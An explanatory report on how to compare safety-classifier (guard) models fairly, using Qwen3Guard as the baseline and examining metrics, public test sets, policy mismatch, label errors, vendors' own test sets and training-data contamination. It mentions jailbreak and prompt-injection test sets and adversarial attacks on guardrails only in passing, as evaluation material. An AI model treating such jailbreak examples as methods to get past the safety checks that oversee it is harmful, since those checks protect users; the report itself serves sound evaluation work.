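# Comparing safety-classifier models fairly: Qwen3Guard as a baseline and vendors' own evaluations

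## What guard models do and why Qwen3Guard is a common baseline

A guard model (also called a safety classifier or guardrail model) is a program, usually a small language model, that classifies text as safe or unsafe. Companies that run chatbots use guard models to check what users type, what the chatbot answers, or both, and then block or review whatever the guard model flags.

When developers release a guard model, they usually publish its test scores alongside those of older models, which serve as baselines, on the same tests. Qwen3Guard, a family of guard models from the Chinese company Alibaba, has been a frequent baseline since late 2025.

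### Inputs and outputs

Prompt classification means judging the user's message alone. For the message "How to make a cake", Qwen3Guard should output two short lines, one with the label "Safe" and one with the harm category "None". The cake question comes from the model's training data. According to the Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), the developers paired it with "How to make a bomb" so that the model would not learn to treat the word "make" as a sign of danger.

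Response classification means judging the AI's answer, with the user's message as context. In its release post for Qwen3Guard, Alibaba's Qwen team gives the example of a user who asks how to make a bomb and an assistant that politely declines. Qwen3Guard labels the response "Safe", with no harm category, and adds a line marking it as a refusal. It labels the question alone "Unsafe", in the category "Violent". The same conversation can therefore get opposite labels in the two tasks, and a model's score on one task is a poor guide to its score on the other.

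What counts as unsafe depends on the safety policy, the written rules for assigning labels. Qwen3Guard's policy has nine categories: violence, non-violent crime, sexual content, personal data, suicide and self-harm, unethical acts, politically sensitive topics, copyright violation and, for prompts only, jailbreaks (attempts to talk a chatbot out of its instructions). Some categories are narrower than their names suggest. "Politically sensitive topics", for example, covers the deliberate spread of demonstrably false information about governments, history or public figures. Qwen3Guard learned this policy in training, whereas a policy-adaptive model is given its policy at the time of use, so an operator can change the rules without retraining it.

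### Counting errors

Guard model scores are calculated from counts of right and wrong labels. The counts in this table are invented. The first two rows describe one guard model on 1,000 prompts, 100 of them unsafe, and the third row describes the same model on 1,000 prompts, 500 of them unsafe.

| Test | Unsafe, flagged | Unsafe, missed | Safe, flagged | Safe, passed | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
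| 100 unsafe, threshold 0.5 | 80 | 20 | 45 | 855 | 64.0 | 80.0 | 71.1 |
| 100 unsafe, threshold 0.8 | 60 | 40 | 9 | 891 | 87.0 | 60.0 | 71.0 |
| 500 unsafe, threshold 0.5 | 400 | 100 | 25 | 475 | 94.1 | 80.0 | 86.5 |

Precision is the share of flagged items that are unsafe. In the first row, the model flags 125 prompts and 80 of them are unsafe, so its precision is 64%. Recall is the share of unsafe items that the model flags, here 80 of 100.

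F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is twice their product divided by their sum. On a scale of 0 to 100, the first row's F1 is 71.1. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two values, so a model can't score well by flagging everything. A model that flagged all 1,000 prompts would have a recall of 100 and a precision of 10. Their ordinary average is 55, but the F1 is only 18.2.

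F1 also depends on which class the tester treats as positive. *UNIGUARD* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026) uses "unsafe", and so does the table. If "safe" were the positive class, the first row's F1 would be 96.3 instead of 71.1, with the same labels. F1 leaves out true negatives, so the 855 safe prompts that the model correctly let through count only when "safe" is the positive class.

For guard models that output a number, the threshold is the score above which the output counts as "unsafe". Shieldstral, a policy-adaptive model from the French company Mistral, receives a yes/no question about a text, such as whether the text promotes violence. *Shieldstral* (Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues, 2026) converts the model's raw scores for the words "yes" and "no" into a single number between 0 and 1 and sets the threshold at 0.5. The threshold can differ between prompts and responses. *YuFeng-XGuard*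 (Alibaba-AAIG, 2026), which describes a guard model from a different Alibaba team, uses 0.5 for prompts and 0.8 for responses.

The first two rows of the table show that a higher threshold can change a model's errors substantially while barely changing its F1. In the second row, the model misses twice as many unsafe prompts but wrongly flags only a fifth as many safe ones. Which result is better depends on how much each kind of error matters to the operator, which F1 doesn't measure.

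Prevalence is the share of items that are unsafe, in a test set or in real traffic. The third row shows the same model at the same threshold, still catching 80% of the unsafe prompts and wrongly flagging 5% of the safe ones. But prevalence has risen from 10% to 50%, which raises the F1 by 15 points. If only one prompt in a hundred were unsafe, the same error rates would give a precision of about 14%, meaning that roughly six of every seven flags would be false alarms. An F1 from a half-unsafe test set is therefore a poor guide to how a guard model will behave in a product where almost all prompts are safe.

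### How Qwen3Guard works

Alibaba released Qwen3Guard in September 2025 in two variants. The generative variant, Qwen3Guard-Gen, reads a complete prompt or response and writes its label as text. The streaming variant, Qwen3Guard-Stream, has two small classifiers on top of the language model's last layer, one for the prompt and one for the response. The response classifier labels each token (a word or piece of a word) as the chatbot writes it, so an operator can cut off an answer midway. To avoid false alarms from a single odd token, the developers flag a response only when the classifier labels two tokens in a row unsafe or controversial.

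Streaming models lose some accuracy because they have to label text before seeing the rest. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* puts the average loss at around two points, but some gaps are larger. On RTP-LX, a multilingual set of prompts, the smallest streaming model has a published average F1 of 64.4, compared with 74.8 for its generative counterpart.

Both variants come in three sizes, with 0.6, 4 and 8 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), so the name Qwen3Guard refers to six models.

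The developers trained the generative variant on more than 1.19 million samples, about 41% of them prompts and 59% responses. Chinese accounts for 27% of the data and English for 22%. People labelled some of the samples, but much of the data is synthetic. Chatbots with safety training rarely produce unsafe answers, so the developers generated these with base models, which lack that training. They also collected the "thinking" text that reasoning models write before they answer. Several larger Qwen models voted on labels for the unlabelled samples, and the resulting safety labels reached an F1 above 90 on a human-labelled validation set. Qwen3Guard's standard for "unsafe" therefore comes to a fair degree from other Qwen models.

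Most earlier guard models have two labels, safe and unsafe. Qwen3Guard adds a third, "controversial", for content whose harmfulness depends on the context or the application. A tester who needs a binary result can count controversial items as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode). On some test sets, this choice changes the F1 score by more than ten points.

Few training items had the middle label, "controversial", so the developers assigned it to more. They split the training data in half and trained two models on the first half, one with extra safe samples and the other with extra unsafe samples, adjusting the ratios so that one model was strict and the other loose. They then ran both models on the second half and labelled an item "controversial" wherever the predictions conflicted. They swapped the halves and repeated the process. In a further round, they used the larger model Qwen3-32B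 as a teacher to correct labelling errors.

The technical report contradicts itself on which training mix produced which model. It first describes a preliminary experiment in which doubling the share of safe samples made a model more permissive, as one would expect. A few lines later, it says the strict model was trained on extra safe samples, which looks like a slip. The label was probably unaffected, because the method uses both models and looks only for conflicts between them.

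The policy defines controversial content as content that might count as safe in one application and unsafe in another. The labeling procedure instead finds content that two models classify differently after training on different proportions of safe and unsafe text. These may overlap a good deal, but a "controversial" label doesn't necessarily record a disagreement between people.

### Why an open model becomes the baseline

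Qwen3Guard is a common baseline partly for practical reasons. Anyone can download it from the model-hosting sites Hugging Face and ModelScope. *Qwen3Guard Gen 8B*, a guide from the makers of vLLM, a popular program for running language models, lists the largest version as running on a single graphics processor, which is within reach of a university group. Mozilla.ai's *Qwen3Guard* documentation describes a ready-made wrapper that classifies the prompt if given only a prompt, and the response if also given an answer.

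The licence matters as much. Qwen3Guard is released under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence that lets anyone use, change and redistribute the files, including commercially, and does not forbid publishing test results. A competitor can therefore run the model and publish the scores without asking Alibaba. Because the released files don't change, a sceptic can download the same version a year later and repeat the test.

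Qwen3Guard is a common baseline partly out of habit. Qwen announced state-of-the-art results at release, which encouraged others to try to beat them, and had itself used open guard models as baselines, including Meta's LlamaGuard and Google's ShieldGemma. Once a few papers include a model, readers start to wonder why other papers leave it out.

Closed moderation services are harder to use in this way. The customer sends text to a company's server and gets a label back. If the company replaces the model behind the service, nobody outside the company can repeat earlier tests. The terms of service can also limit what a customer may publish, so a tester has to read them before planning a comparison. Alibaba also has a closed service, Alibaba Cloud AI Guardrails, which it describes as powered by Qwen3Guard technology, but the service may score differently from the downloaded model.

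Some published comparisons still include closed models. Pham and colleagues include two, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, though both are general-purpose models rather than dedicated moderation services.

### Who uses it, and how current it is

At least four guard-model papers of 2026 compare their models with Qwen3Guard, and they do not all use the same one.

In January, *YuFeng-XGuard* reported separate strict-mode and loose-mode results for all three sizes of Qwen3Guard's generative variant. In July, Calvi and colleagues used the 8-billion-parameter size as one of ten baselines for Shieldstral and averaged its results across the two modes. In October, Pham and colleagues, at Monash University and Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group, used the two smaller generative models as baselines. They also built their own guard model by training the smallest one further, which the licence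 allows. In November, Alibaba AAIG published *PGuard* (2026), from the same team as YuFeng-XGuard. PGuard works from the internal signals of the chatbot it protects, and the paper uses Qwen3Guard to represent the usual alternative, a separate guard model.

Alibaba has two newer guard models, YuFeng-XGuard and PGuard, but they come from another team and do not carry the Qwen name, so whether they count as successors to Qwen3Guard is a matter of definition. Qwen3Guard is built on Qwen3, and *Welcome Qwen 4* (merve and Yakefu, 2026) introduced Qwen4 on Hugging Face's blog on December 4, 2026. The newest uploads on Qwen's *Collections* page at that time were Qwen4 models and included no guard model, though a newer Qwen guard model could be elsewhere on the site. Alibaba's own researchers were still using Qwen3Guard for comparison in November, which suggests that no replacement was available then.

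Qwen3Guard is over fourteen months old, and the models it is built on are no longer Alibaba's latest. It is still useful for comparing newer guard models with one another because it is so widely used. But outperforming a model from September 2025 doesn't show that a new guard model is the best an operator can get today.

The age is easy to look up, but a claim to outperform Qwen3Guard can leave out details that are harder to find. Its six models, two modes and two tasks allow 24 different comparisons, even before the choice of test set. The makers of a dataset usually divide it into a training split and a test split. If test items or close copies of them end up in a model's training data, which is called contamination, its score will overstate its performance. The code, the prompt template, the settings and the parser that turns the model's output into a label can also change the result.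 The tester is often the company selling the new model. What has to be equal between the two models, and what does the tester have to disclose, for "outperforms Qwen3Guard" to be meaningful?

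## Choosing the test sets

A fair comparison requires both models to label the same items. Guard-model developers mostly choose from the same small group of public test sets, and much of that selection comes from *WildGuard* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024). *WildGuard* tested a guard model from the Allen Institute for AI on a range of public sets and a new one, WildGuardTest. Qwen's developers largely copied that selection for their English tests. Later papers also use many of the same sets. For example, OpenAI Moderation, BeaverTails and WildGuardTest appear in both *ExpGuard* (2026), on moderation in specialised domains, and *Taxonomy-Adaptive Moderation Model with Robust Guardrails for Large Language Models* (2025), on a guard model from the games company Roblox.

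### The public sets

The counts in this table come from Rao and colleagues, except those for Aegis 2.0, which came out after their paper. The percentages are new calculations from the counts. Several of the sets draw on HH-RLHF, a public collection of conversations from the AI company Anthropic. In many of these conversations, a person tries to provoke a harmful answer.

| Test set | Maker | Size | Source of the text | Who labelled it | Share unsafe |
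|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | Zi Lin and others | 2,853 prompts | Real users of an online demo of the Vicuna chatbot | Human annotators, by majority vote | 13% |
| OpenAI Moderation | OpenAI | 1,680 prompts | Prompts released by OpenAI | OpenAI, in eight categories | 31% |
| Aegis | Nvidia | 359 prompts | HH-RLHF | Human annotators | 65% |
| Aegis 2.0 | Nvidia | – | Extended version of Aegis, with prompts and responses | – | – |
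| WildGuardTest | Allen Institute for AI | 1,725 prompts with responses | Synthetic prompts, answers from several models | Three paid annotators per item, then a check with GPT-4 | 44–46% of prompts, 17% of responses |
| HarmBench, prompts | Mantas Mazeika and others | 239 prompts | Requests meant to elicit harmful behaviour | Harmful by design | 100% |
| HarmBench, responses | Mantas Mazeika and others | 602 responses | Answers to plain requests and automated jailbreaks | Labels supplied with the set | 45% |
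| SimpleSafetyTests | Bertie Vidgen and others | 100 prompts | Written by the makers | Harmful by design | 100% |
| BeaverTails | Peking University | 3,021 responses, sampled from 33,400 | Mostly HH-RLHF prompts, answers from the small model Alpaca-7B | Human annotators | 57% |
| SafeRLHF | Peking University | 2,000 responses, sampled | BeaverTails prompts, answers from Alpaca models | Human annotators | 50% |
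| XSTest, responses | Paul Röttger and others (prompts), Allen Institute for AI (responses) | 446 responses | Harmless prompts that sound dangerous, and harmful counterparts | Paid annotators | 17% |

Rao and colleagues give conflicting counts for two of these sets. Their text lists 368 harmful XSTest responses and 78 benign ones, while their table has the reverse. The table must be right, because the annotators marked 178 of 449 XSTest responses as refusals, and refusals are almost never harmful, so there cannot be 368 harmful responses. For WildGuardTest, one table adds up to 1,756 labelled prompts, more than the 1,725 the set started with, and another adds up to 1,699, so the last column gives a range.

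Papers that name the same test set may not use the same items from it. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) uses 2,000 BeaverTails responses instead of 3,021. On SafeRLHF, Meta's Llama Guard 3 scores 45.2 in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* and 88.9 in *YuFeng-XGuard*, and WildGuard scores 64.2 and 92.6. The most likely explanation is that the two teams drew different samples, perhaps with very different shares of unsafe responses. Whatever the reason, a tester can't safely compare a new score with a rival's score copied from another paper. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026), which compares guard models and general-purpose models on seven datasets, avoids this problem by publishing the ID of every item.

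The sets also overlap. Aegis, BeaverTails and SafeRLHF all draw on HH-RLHF, so a model that does well on this style of prompt gets credit for it three times in an average. The answers in BeaverTails and SafeRLHF come from small research models that write quite differently from 2026 chatbots. HarmBench's prompts and SimpleSafetyTests contain no safe items, so a model can't lose points there for false alarms. ToxicChat, with its real users and low share of unsafe prompts, is probably closest to everyday traffic.

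### When a model follows different rules

Each of these sets has its own safety policy. The Aegis policy has 13 categories, including illegal weapons, regulated substances and profanity. OpenAI Moderation has eight, which cover sexual content, hate, harassment, violence and self-harm. A user's question about where to buy illegal drugs is unsafe under the Aegis policy, but it fits none of OpenAI's categories and would count as safe there. A guard model that applied the Aegis rules perfectly would flag such a request in both sets, and OpenAI Moderation would count that as an error.

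This is policy mismatch, and its effect on scores can be large. The F1 scores below come from the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*.

| Guard model | Aegis | OpenAI Moderation |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuard-7B | 89.4 | 72.1 |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 70.3 | 82.1 |
| Qwen3Guard-8B, strict mode | 91.4 | 68.8 |
| Qwen3Guard-8B, loose mode | 76.0 | 81.3 |

WildGuard scores 19 points higher than Google's ShieldGemma on Aegis but 10 points lower on OpenAI Moderation. A tester who used only one of these sets could make either model rank higher by choosing the set.

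Qwen's developers also plotted precision and recall separately for several guard models, which helps explain the reversal. WildGuard fits the Aegis labels well, but on OpenAI Moderation it flags many prompts that OpenAI labeled safe.

WildGuard and ShieldGemma differ in many ways besides policy, but the two Qwen3Guard rows come from the same model. Counting "controversial" items as safe lowers its score by 15 points on Aegis and raises it by 12 on OpenAI Moderation. Nvidia's Aegis-Guard shows a similar but weaker pattern. The Aegis data labels ambiguous cases "Needs Caution", and Nvidia released one version of its guard model that treats these as harmful and another that treats them as benign. In Rao and colleagues' tests, the permissive version scored two points lower on Aegis and seven points higher on OpenAI Moderation.

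According to Qwen's developers, the mismatch is larger for prompts than for responses. Their hypothesis, which seems plausible, is that some dataset makers let a borderline prompt through and trust the chatbot to answer it safely, while others want to stop the prompt before it reaches the chatbot.

Some models cover fewer harms than a test set does. ShieldGemma has four categories: sexually explicit content, dangerous content, hate and harassment. WildGuardTest also includes privacy violations, misinformation and copyright, and ShieldGemma-9B scores 54.2 on it. The total doesn't show how much of that shortfall comes from missing categories and how much from poor detection. A tester could find out by scoring ShieldGemma separately on the categories it is meant to cover.

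Other evidence suggests that policy affects a sizeable share of items. The developers of YuFeng-XGuard collected training data from many public sources and relabelled it under a single policy. Some labels flipped between safe and unsafe, and the developers filtered out conflicting samples, about a tenth of the data. *CourtGuard* (2026) describes a system in which language models debate whether a text breaks a written policy. With one industry policy to consult, the system agreed with 84.0% of the labels in JailJudge, a set of jailbreak conversations. Agreement rose to 88.7% when its developers added OpenAI's usage policies and kept the underlying model and debate procedure the same.

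For a policy-adaptive model, the tester can supply the test set's own rules. *Llama Guard* (2023), the paper on Meta's first guard model, did this by putting short descriptions of each dataset's categories into the model's input. This is a sensible test of whether a model can follow instructions. But it doesn't help a model with a fixed policy, such as Qwen3Guard, so a comparison between the two kinds partly measures the benefit of being given the rules.

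*PolyGuard* (2025), which presents a guard model for 17 languages, uses GPT-4o to label the prompts in two test sets that lacked suitable labels, once under Llama Guard 3's policy and once under Aegis's. A guard model that does well under both sets of labels is a safer choice than one that does well under only one, although both sets depend on GPT-4o's judgement.

Testers also make policy choices when a dataset has a scale instead of a yes/no label. For RTP-LX, a multilingual set, PolyGuard's developers counted every toxicity score above 1 as unsafe. For ToxiGen, a set of statements about social groups, Hu counted scores of 4 and 5 as unsafe and 1 and 2 as safe, and dropped the 3s. Dropping the 3s makes the test cleaner and easier, because it removes the items on which models are most likely to differ.

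A tester who must use fixed-policy models should therefore choose sets whose rules resemble those of the intended product, label each set strict or permissive, and publish precision and recall for each. If a model over-flags on the permissive sets but does well on the strict ones, its policy is probably stricter than that of the permissive sets. Low precision and low recall on the same set are harder to attribute to a difference in strictness.

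### Wrong labels

Some labels are wrong even by the test set's own rules. In *Unmasking and Improving Data Credibility*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2023) searched for such errors in BeaverTails, SafeRLHF and other safety datasets. Their algorithm turns each text into a list of numbers, uses these numbers to find the most similar texts, and flags the label if those texts are labelled differently. It flagged 6.96% of the labels in BeaverTails and 4.46% of those in SafeRLHF.

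In one BeaverTails item, a user asks how to hack Amazon to get free books, and the assistant answers that this can't be done legally. The dataset labels the exchange "unsafe". SafeRLHF labels a list of insults for French people "safe". Both labels look like real mistakes, but people didn't check every flagged item, so the percentages are estimates. They also describe the datasets in general, not the particular samples that guard-model papers use.

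Even so, errors on this scale limit what a score can show. If 7% of the labels in the BeaverTails sample were wrong, spread evenly over safe and unsafe items, a guard model that judged every response correctly would get an F1 of about 94 (a new calculation from the counts in the first table). In strict mode, the three sizes of Qwen3Guard score between 86.1 and 86.6 on BeaverTails. With labels of this quality, claims that one model beats another by half a point deserve no weight.

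WildGuardTest's labelling is better documented. Rao and colleagues had three people label each item and measured their agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for agreement at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.55 for prompt harmfulness and 0.50 for response harmfulness. The researchers took the majority label, removed items without one, and inspected those where GPT-4 disagreed with the annotators. This probably caught many careless errors. But a kappa of 0.5 means that the annotators often disagreed about what was harmful, and for those items the "correct" answer is whatever two of the three chose.

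Correcting the labels can itself introduce bias. *GuardReasoner* (2025), which presents a guard model that writes out its reasoning, sampled items that its largest model had got wrong according to the original labels. It showed three annotators the model's predictions and explanations and asked them to relabel the items. With the corrected labels, the model's average F1 on six prompt sets rose from 81.1 to 89.9. GPT-4o, prompted to reason step by step, rose from 78.0 to 81.3. Llama Guard 3 gained less than a point on average, and its score on OpenAI Moderation fell by two points.

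Many of the new labels may well be right, but every changed label turned one of GuardReasoner's errors into a correct answer, while wrong labels that matched its predictions stayed. The annotators had also just read the reasoning the model generated for its answer. A fairer correction would have people check a random sample, or all items on which any two of the models disagree, without seeing which model gave which answer.

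It is often hard to tell whether a label is wrong or follows a different policy. *CourtGuard* lists examples from JailJudge that it considers mislabelled. In one, a chatbot explains how to treat diabetes with cinnamon and raw eggs, and JailJudge labels the response safe. *CourtGuard* counts it as unsafe because an industry policy forbids harmful false information. The response is certainly bad medical advice, but the label is an error only if JailJudge's annotators had a rule against such advice.

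An audit by Hu suggests that many labels are at least consistent with their own dataset's rules. Two AI models relabelled 150 items from six datasets, including BeaverTails, XSTest, WildGuard and Aegis, under each dataset's released policy and without seeing the existing labels. They agreed closely with those labels, with kappas of 0.89 and 0.87. With only 25 items per dataset and no human judges, the audit can't rule out an error rate of several percent. Its results fit the view that the big reversals between Aegis and OpenAI Moderation come mainly from policy rather than careless labelling.

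### How a vendor's own test set changes the average

Vendors often add their own test set to the public ones. An unweighted average counts that set as much as any other, however unusual its contents. The next table shows two cases, and its last column gives new calculations based on the published scores.

| Test and guard model | Vendor's set | Published average F1 | Average without that set |
|---|---|---|---|
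| Chinese prompts, Qwen3Guard-8B (better mode for each set) | PolST | 85.1 | 83.4 |
| Chinese prompts, PolyGuard | PolST | 68.4 | 78.5 |
| Responses, YuFeng-XGuard-8B | S-Eval | 85.7 | 84.9 |
| Responses, Qwen3Guard-8B, loose mode | S-Eval | 82.6 | 85.9 |
| Responses, Qwen3Guard-8B, strict mode | S-Eval | 83.6 | 84.4 |

PolST is an in-house Qwen dataset on politically sensitive topics. It includes 1,412 prompts, 61% of them harmful by Qwen's labels. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* averages Chinese prompt scores across PolST and translated versions of ToxicChat and WildGuardTest. On that average, Qwen3Guard-8B scores 16.7 points higher than PolyGuard, its closest rival. The gap is 40 points on PolST alone, and the average gap falls to 4.9 points when PolST is excluded.

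Even the 4.9 figure depends on Qwen3Guard using loose mode for ToxicChat and strict mode for WildGuardTest. With strict mode on both, Qwen3Guard-8B would average 78.0, about half a point below PolyGuard. With loose mode on both, it would lead by about three points.

A program that flagged every prompt in PolST would get an F1 of 75.8, but PolyGuard scores 48.3 and Nvidia's NemoGuard scores 5.7. These scores mean that the rivals let most of the prompts through, as one would expect from models whose policies don't treat them as unsafe. Qwen3Guard-8B scores only 72.3 in loose mode, which is also lower than flagging everything. PolST may measure something that matters to a company operating in China, but scores on it are little evidence of how well PolyGuard detects the harms its developers trained it to detect.

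PolST has a similar effect on the Chinese response scores. Qwen3Guard-8B leads its closest rival, NemoGuard, by 24 points in the published average. Without PolST, the closest rival is WildGuard, and the lead is about 10 points. The public sets alone would have been enough to show that Qwen3Guard wins clearly.

In the response tests in *YuFeng-XGuard*, YuFeng-XGuard-8B has a higher published average than Qwen3Guard-8B, with Qwen3Guard in either loose or strict mode. Removing S-Eval, the vendor's own test set, reverses the order in loose mode, where Qwen3Guard then leads 85.9 to 84.9. In strict mode, Qwen3Guard still trails by half a point.

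S-Eval is not an outside benchmark for YuFeng-XGuard, although the model's developers write that they wanted an established, open set of risk categories rather than a proprietary one with its own biases. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2024) wrote *S-Eval* at Zhejiang University and Alibaba Group. Five of YuFeng-XGuard's nine core contributors have the same names as S-Eval authors, including Yuan and Chen, so many of the same people appear to have helped make both the model and one of its tests. S-Eval's test prompts also come from an Alibaba model, a version of Qwen-14B-Chat that Yuan and colleagues trained to write risky requests.

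YuFeng-XGuard's developers adopted S-Eval's categories as the model's default policy and describe the S-Eval data as a key foundation of its training data. That training data may therefore be contaminated with test items. Even if it isn't, YuFeng-XGuard had learned S-Eval's rules and style of prompt, which Qwen3Guard had not.

The results for GPT-OSS-SafeGuard-20B, a policy-adaptive model from OpenAI, hint at how much the rules matter. The testers gave it the annotation standards they had written for YuFeng-XGuard's training data. On S-Eval responses it scored 86.9, against 91.1 for YuFeng-XGuard-8B and 78.5 for Qwen3Guard-8B in strict mode. Its average over the other response sets is the lowest of the three. But on S-Eval prompts it did no better than Qwen3Guard, so access to the rules can't be the whole explanation.

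The prompt results depend less on S-Eval. Without it, YuFeng-XGuard-8B still leads Qwen3Guard-8B in loose mode by 81.7 to 78.7. Most of that lead comes from a public set of harmless prompts that tend to provoke refusals, where YuFeng-XGuard-8B scores 41.9 and Qwen3Guard-8B scores 21.5. Different people made that set, so there is no comparable reason to exclude it.

*YuFeng-XGuard* also uses versions of S-Eval in other tests. Its average for jailbreak prompts covers three sets, which are one from S-Eval, one from an Alibaba security contest, and StrongReject. YuFeng-XGuard-8B leads Qwen3Guard-8B in strict mode by 97.6 to 93.7 across all three, but by only 100.0 to 99.8 on StrongReject. The test of whether models wrongly block helpful, harmless answers uses only S-Eval 2.0.

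### When a vendor's own set is justified

Excluding vendors' own test sets would leave important things untested. The public sets described above are mainly in English, and Qwen's other Chinese tests are machine translations of English data. Translating an English prompt doesn't turn it into something a Chinese user would ask, and a translated set will miss harms that arise mainly in Chinese. A company that sells moderation in Chinese therefore has good reason to write its own test. Vendors also have good reason to write tests for new kinds of text, such as the "thinking" of reasoning models, and for new abilities, such as the adaptability that Mistral tested with its own data for Shieldstral.

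The vendor should release the test data, report the results separately, and keep them out of the headline average. Releasing the data lets others check the labels and run their own models. Reporting the results separately lets operators who need that coverage find them and everyone else ignore them. Keeping them out of the average prevents a general claim from depending on one unusual test.

When a vendor releases its own test set, other developers can test their models on it, as happened with Qwen's "Think" set. Qwen's developers took prompts from BeaverTails, had reasoning models answer them, labelled the thinking and the answers by hand, and published the result. YuFeng-XGuard's developers then used the set in their own comparison, where their smallest model scored 87.3 and beat every version of Qwen3Guard. WildGuardTest also began as a vendor's own set, and Qwen3Guard-8B in strict mode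 matches WildGuard's score of 88.9 on it.

Qwen included Think in its average for English responses. Leaving it out reduces Qwen3Guard-8B's lead over WildGuard from 4.0 points to 2.5 but doesn't change the order. Releasing a test set isn't enough by itself. S-Eval's makers published the benchmark, but it still reversed the ranking in a comparison that some of them ran.

Some data can't be released, for instance because it contains private messages or working attack instructions. The vendor can still publish the policy, the instructions to annotators, the counts and a few harmless examples. Readers should give such a result less weight, and there is even more reason to leave it out of an average. For Chinese prompts, Qwen could have separately reported 83.4 against PolyGuard's 78.5 on the translated public sets and 88.6 against 48.3 on PolST, noting that PolST follows Qwen's own policy on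 political content.

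## Checking whether a model has already seen the test data

Even a carefully chosen test set gives an unfair comparison if one of the models has, in effect, trained on it. This can happen in three ways, only one of which is an error.

Contamination is an error in which test items or close copies end up in the training data. Developers may also train on a dataset's training split and test on its test split. This is legitimate, because dataset makers publish training splits for this purpose, but it gives the model an advantage over any rival that hasn't learned the dataset's rules and style. Developers can gain a similar advantage without using the dataset at all, by generating training text in much the same way as the test text was generated.

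Some researchers use "contamination" for all of this. *When Benchmarks Leak* (2026), a paper on correcting inflated scores, counts exact copies, items with the same meaning, and any training data drawn from the same distribution as the test, such as the other half of a random split. The narrower sense is more useful for comparing guard models, because the remedies differ. Developers have to remove copied test items, but if they trained on a dataset's training split, they only have to disclose it, though ideally they would also train the rival model on it.

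### Copied test items

Test items can get into training data by accident, and in large numbers. *Baszta* (2026) reports a check of the training data for a Polish safety classifier, also called Baszta. Its developers searched the data for items from public Polish benchmarks, ignoring differences in spacing and capital letters. They found 899 of the 900 items in the PL-Guard test set and 765 of the 900 in its adversarial version. PL-Guard's careful labels had made it attractive both as a benchmark and as training data, and the developers had collected both test splits for training without noticing. They excluded both from the evaluation.

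*HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) reports a less extreme case involving a guard model aimed at jailbreaks and similar attacks. When its developers cleaned their training data, they checked it against four internal test sets but not against the public ones. After training, they found that 21.3% of the 1,964 Aegis 2.0 test prompts overlapped with the training data, 176 of them word for word. The overlap was 10.0% for a set of S-Eval attacks and 3.2% for ToxicChat.

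A search for copies of test items in the training data usually starts with exact matches and then moves to looser ones. The *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report* (2025), on a cybersecurity language model, describes a search for verbatim copies, then for shared sequences of eight words, and then for training texts with a similar meaning.

Simpler searches miss translated copies of test items. HiveTraceGuard-Pro's developers used a Russian and an English test of prompt injection (instructions hidden in text that a chatbot processes), both built from the same items. Their audit found 27.1% overlap for the Russian test and 0.07% for the English one. Qwen's developers translated training data into 15 languages and also tested on translated sets, so a plain text search of their data could miss many copies.

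### Training splits and similar text

The tables in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* show the advantage of training on a benchmark's own training split. Nvidia trained NemoGuard on the Aegis 2.0 training split. NemoGuard has the highest Aegis 2.0 scores of any model, with 86.8 on prompts and 87.6 on responses, but its average across all the English sets is several points below Qwen3Guard's. The Allen Institute for AI trained WildGuard on WildGuardTest's companion training set, and WildGuard ties for first place on WildGuardTest prompts. It trails both NemoGuard and PolyGuard on responses, so training on the matching split doesn't guarantee the top score.

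Qwen's "Think" test set resembles part of Qwen3Guard's training data, since both consist of reasoning models' output. The training text came from QwQ, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1, among others, but Qwen's developers don't name the models behind Think. Qwen3Guard-8B scores 84.0 on it in strict mode, and WildGuard scores 71.4. Much of that gap is probably because Qwen3Guard is better at judging this kind of text, which is useful to anyone running a reasoning model. But if the same models wrote the training text and the test text, the score overstates how well Qwen3Guard would handle a reasoning model whose output wasn't in its training data.

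Mistral's developers took more care to separate test data from training data. According to *Shieldstral*, they generated a validation set with the same language models as the training data, and a test set with different models and different starting texts. The model scored 88.7 on the validation set and 91.3 on the test set. Familiarity with the writing of the models that generated its training data doesn't seem to have helped it much, unless the test set was also easier.

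Training on similar tasks did help. A version of Shieldstral trained only on public data scored 61.1 on the validation set. Adding 4.4 million generated samples, made by a similar procedure, raised the score to 84.4. Some of the improvement must come from the adaptability that Mistral wanted to teach. But Shieldstral was also trained on this type of question, an advantage that its rivals lacked, as far as anyone knows.

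### What developers disclose

Some developers name their datasets and report overlap, and others do neither. RouteGuard, a system of several specialised guard models, is the most open of the examples below. Mo, Wen and colleagues (2026) built it and tested it on their own benchmark, GuardZoo, in *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails*.

| Guard model | Disclosed training data | Disclosed handling of test items |
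|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard | 1.19 million samples, source datasets not named | No removal described |
| Shieldstral | 45.2 million open-source text samples plus generated data, datasets not named | All evaluation samples held out, no overlap figures |
| HiveTraceGuard-Pro | 464,092 rows | Overlap measured after training and reported for four tests |
| Baszta | Training sources audited | Two benchmarks excluded because of overlap |
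| RouteGuard | Nine named datasets, with counts | Two datasets held out entirely, 20% of the rest held out |

The Qwen3Guard Technical Report explains in some detail how Qwen's developers generated prompts from "seed" examples, but not where the seeds came from. It mentions source datasets only in passing, in a section on limitations. It does not describe searching the training data for test items or removing them.

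This doesn't show that Qwen3Guard is contaminated. Its scores are weak evidence against the crudest form of contamination, memorising test items together with their labels, because a model that had done so should score close to 100. Qwen3Guard-8B scores at most 70.5 on SafeRLHF and 86.6 on BeaverTails. But Qwen's developers used other models to correct the labels in their training data. If that data included test items, some may have had different labels from those in the test set, which would make the contamination harder to see in the scores. Nobody outside Alibaba can search the training data to check.

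### Young's public and new prompts

An outsider can instead compare a model's performance on old and new prompts. Young did this for ten guard models with 1,445 prompts in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (November 2025). Qwen3Guard-8B classified the most prompts correctly (85.3%), followed by WildGuard (82.8%).

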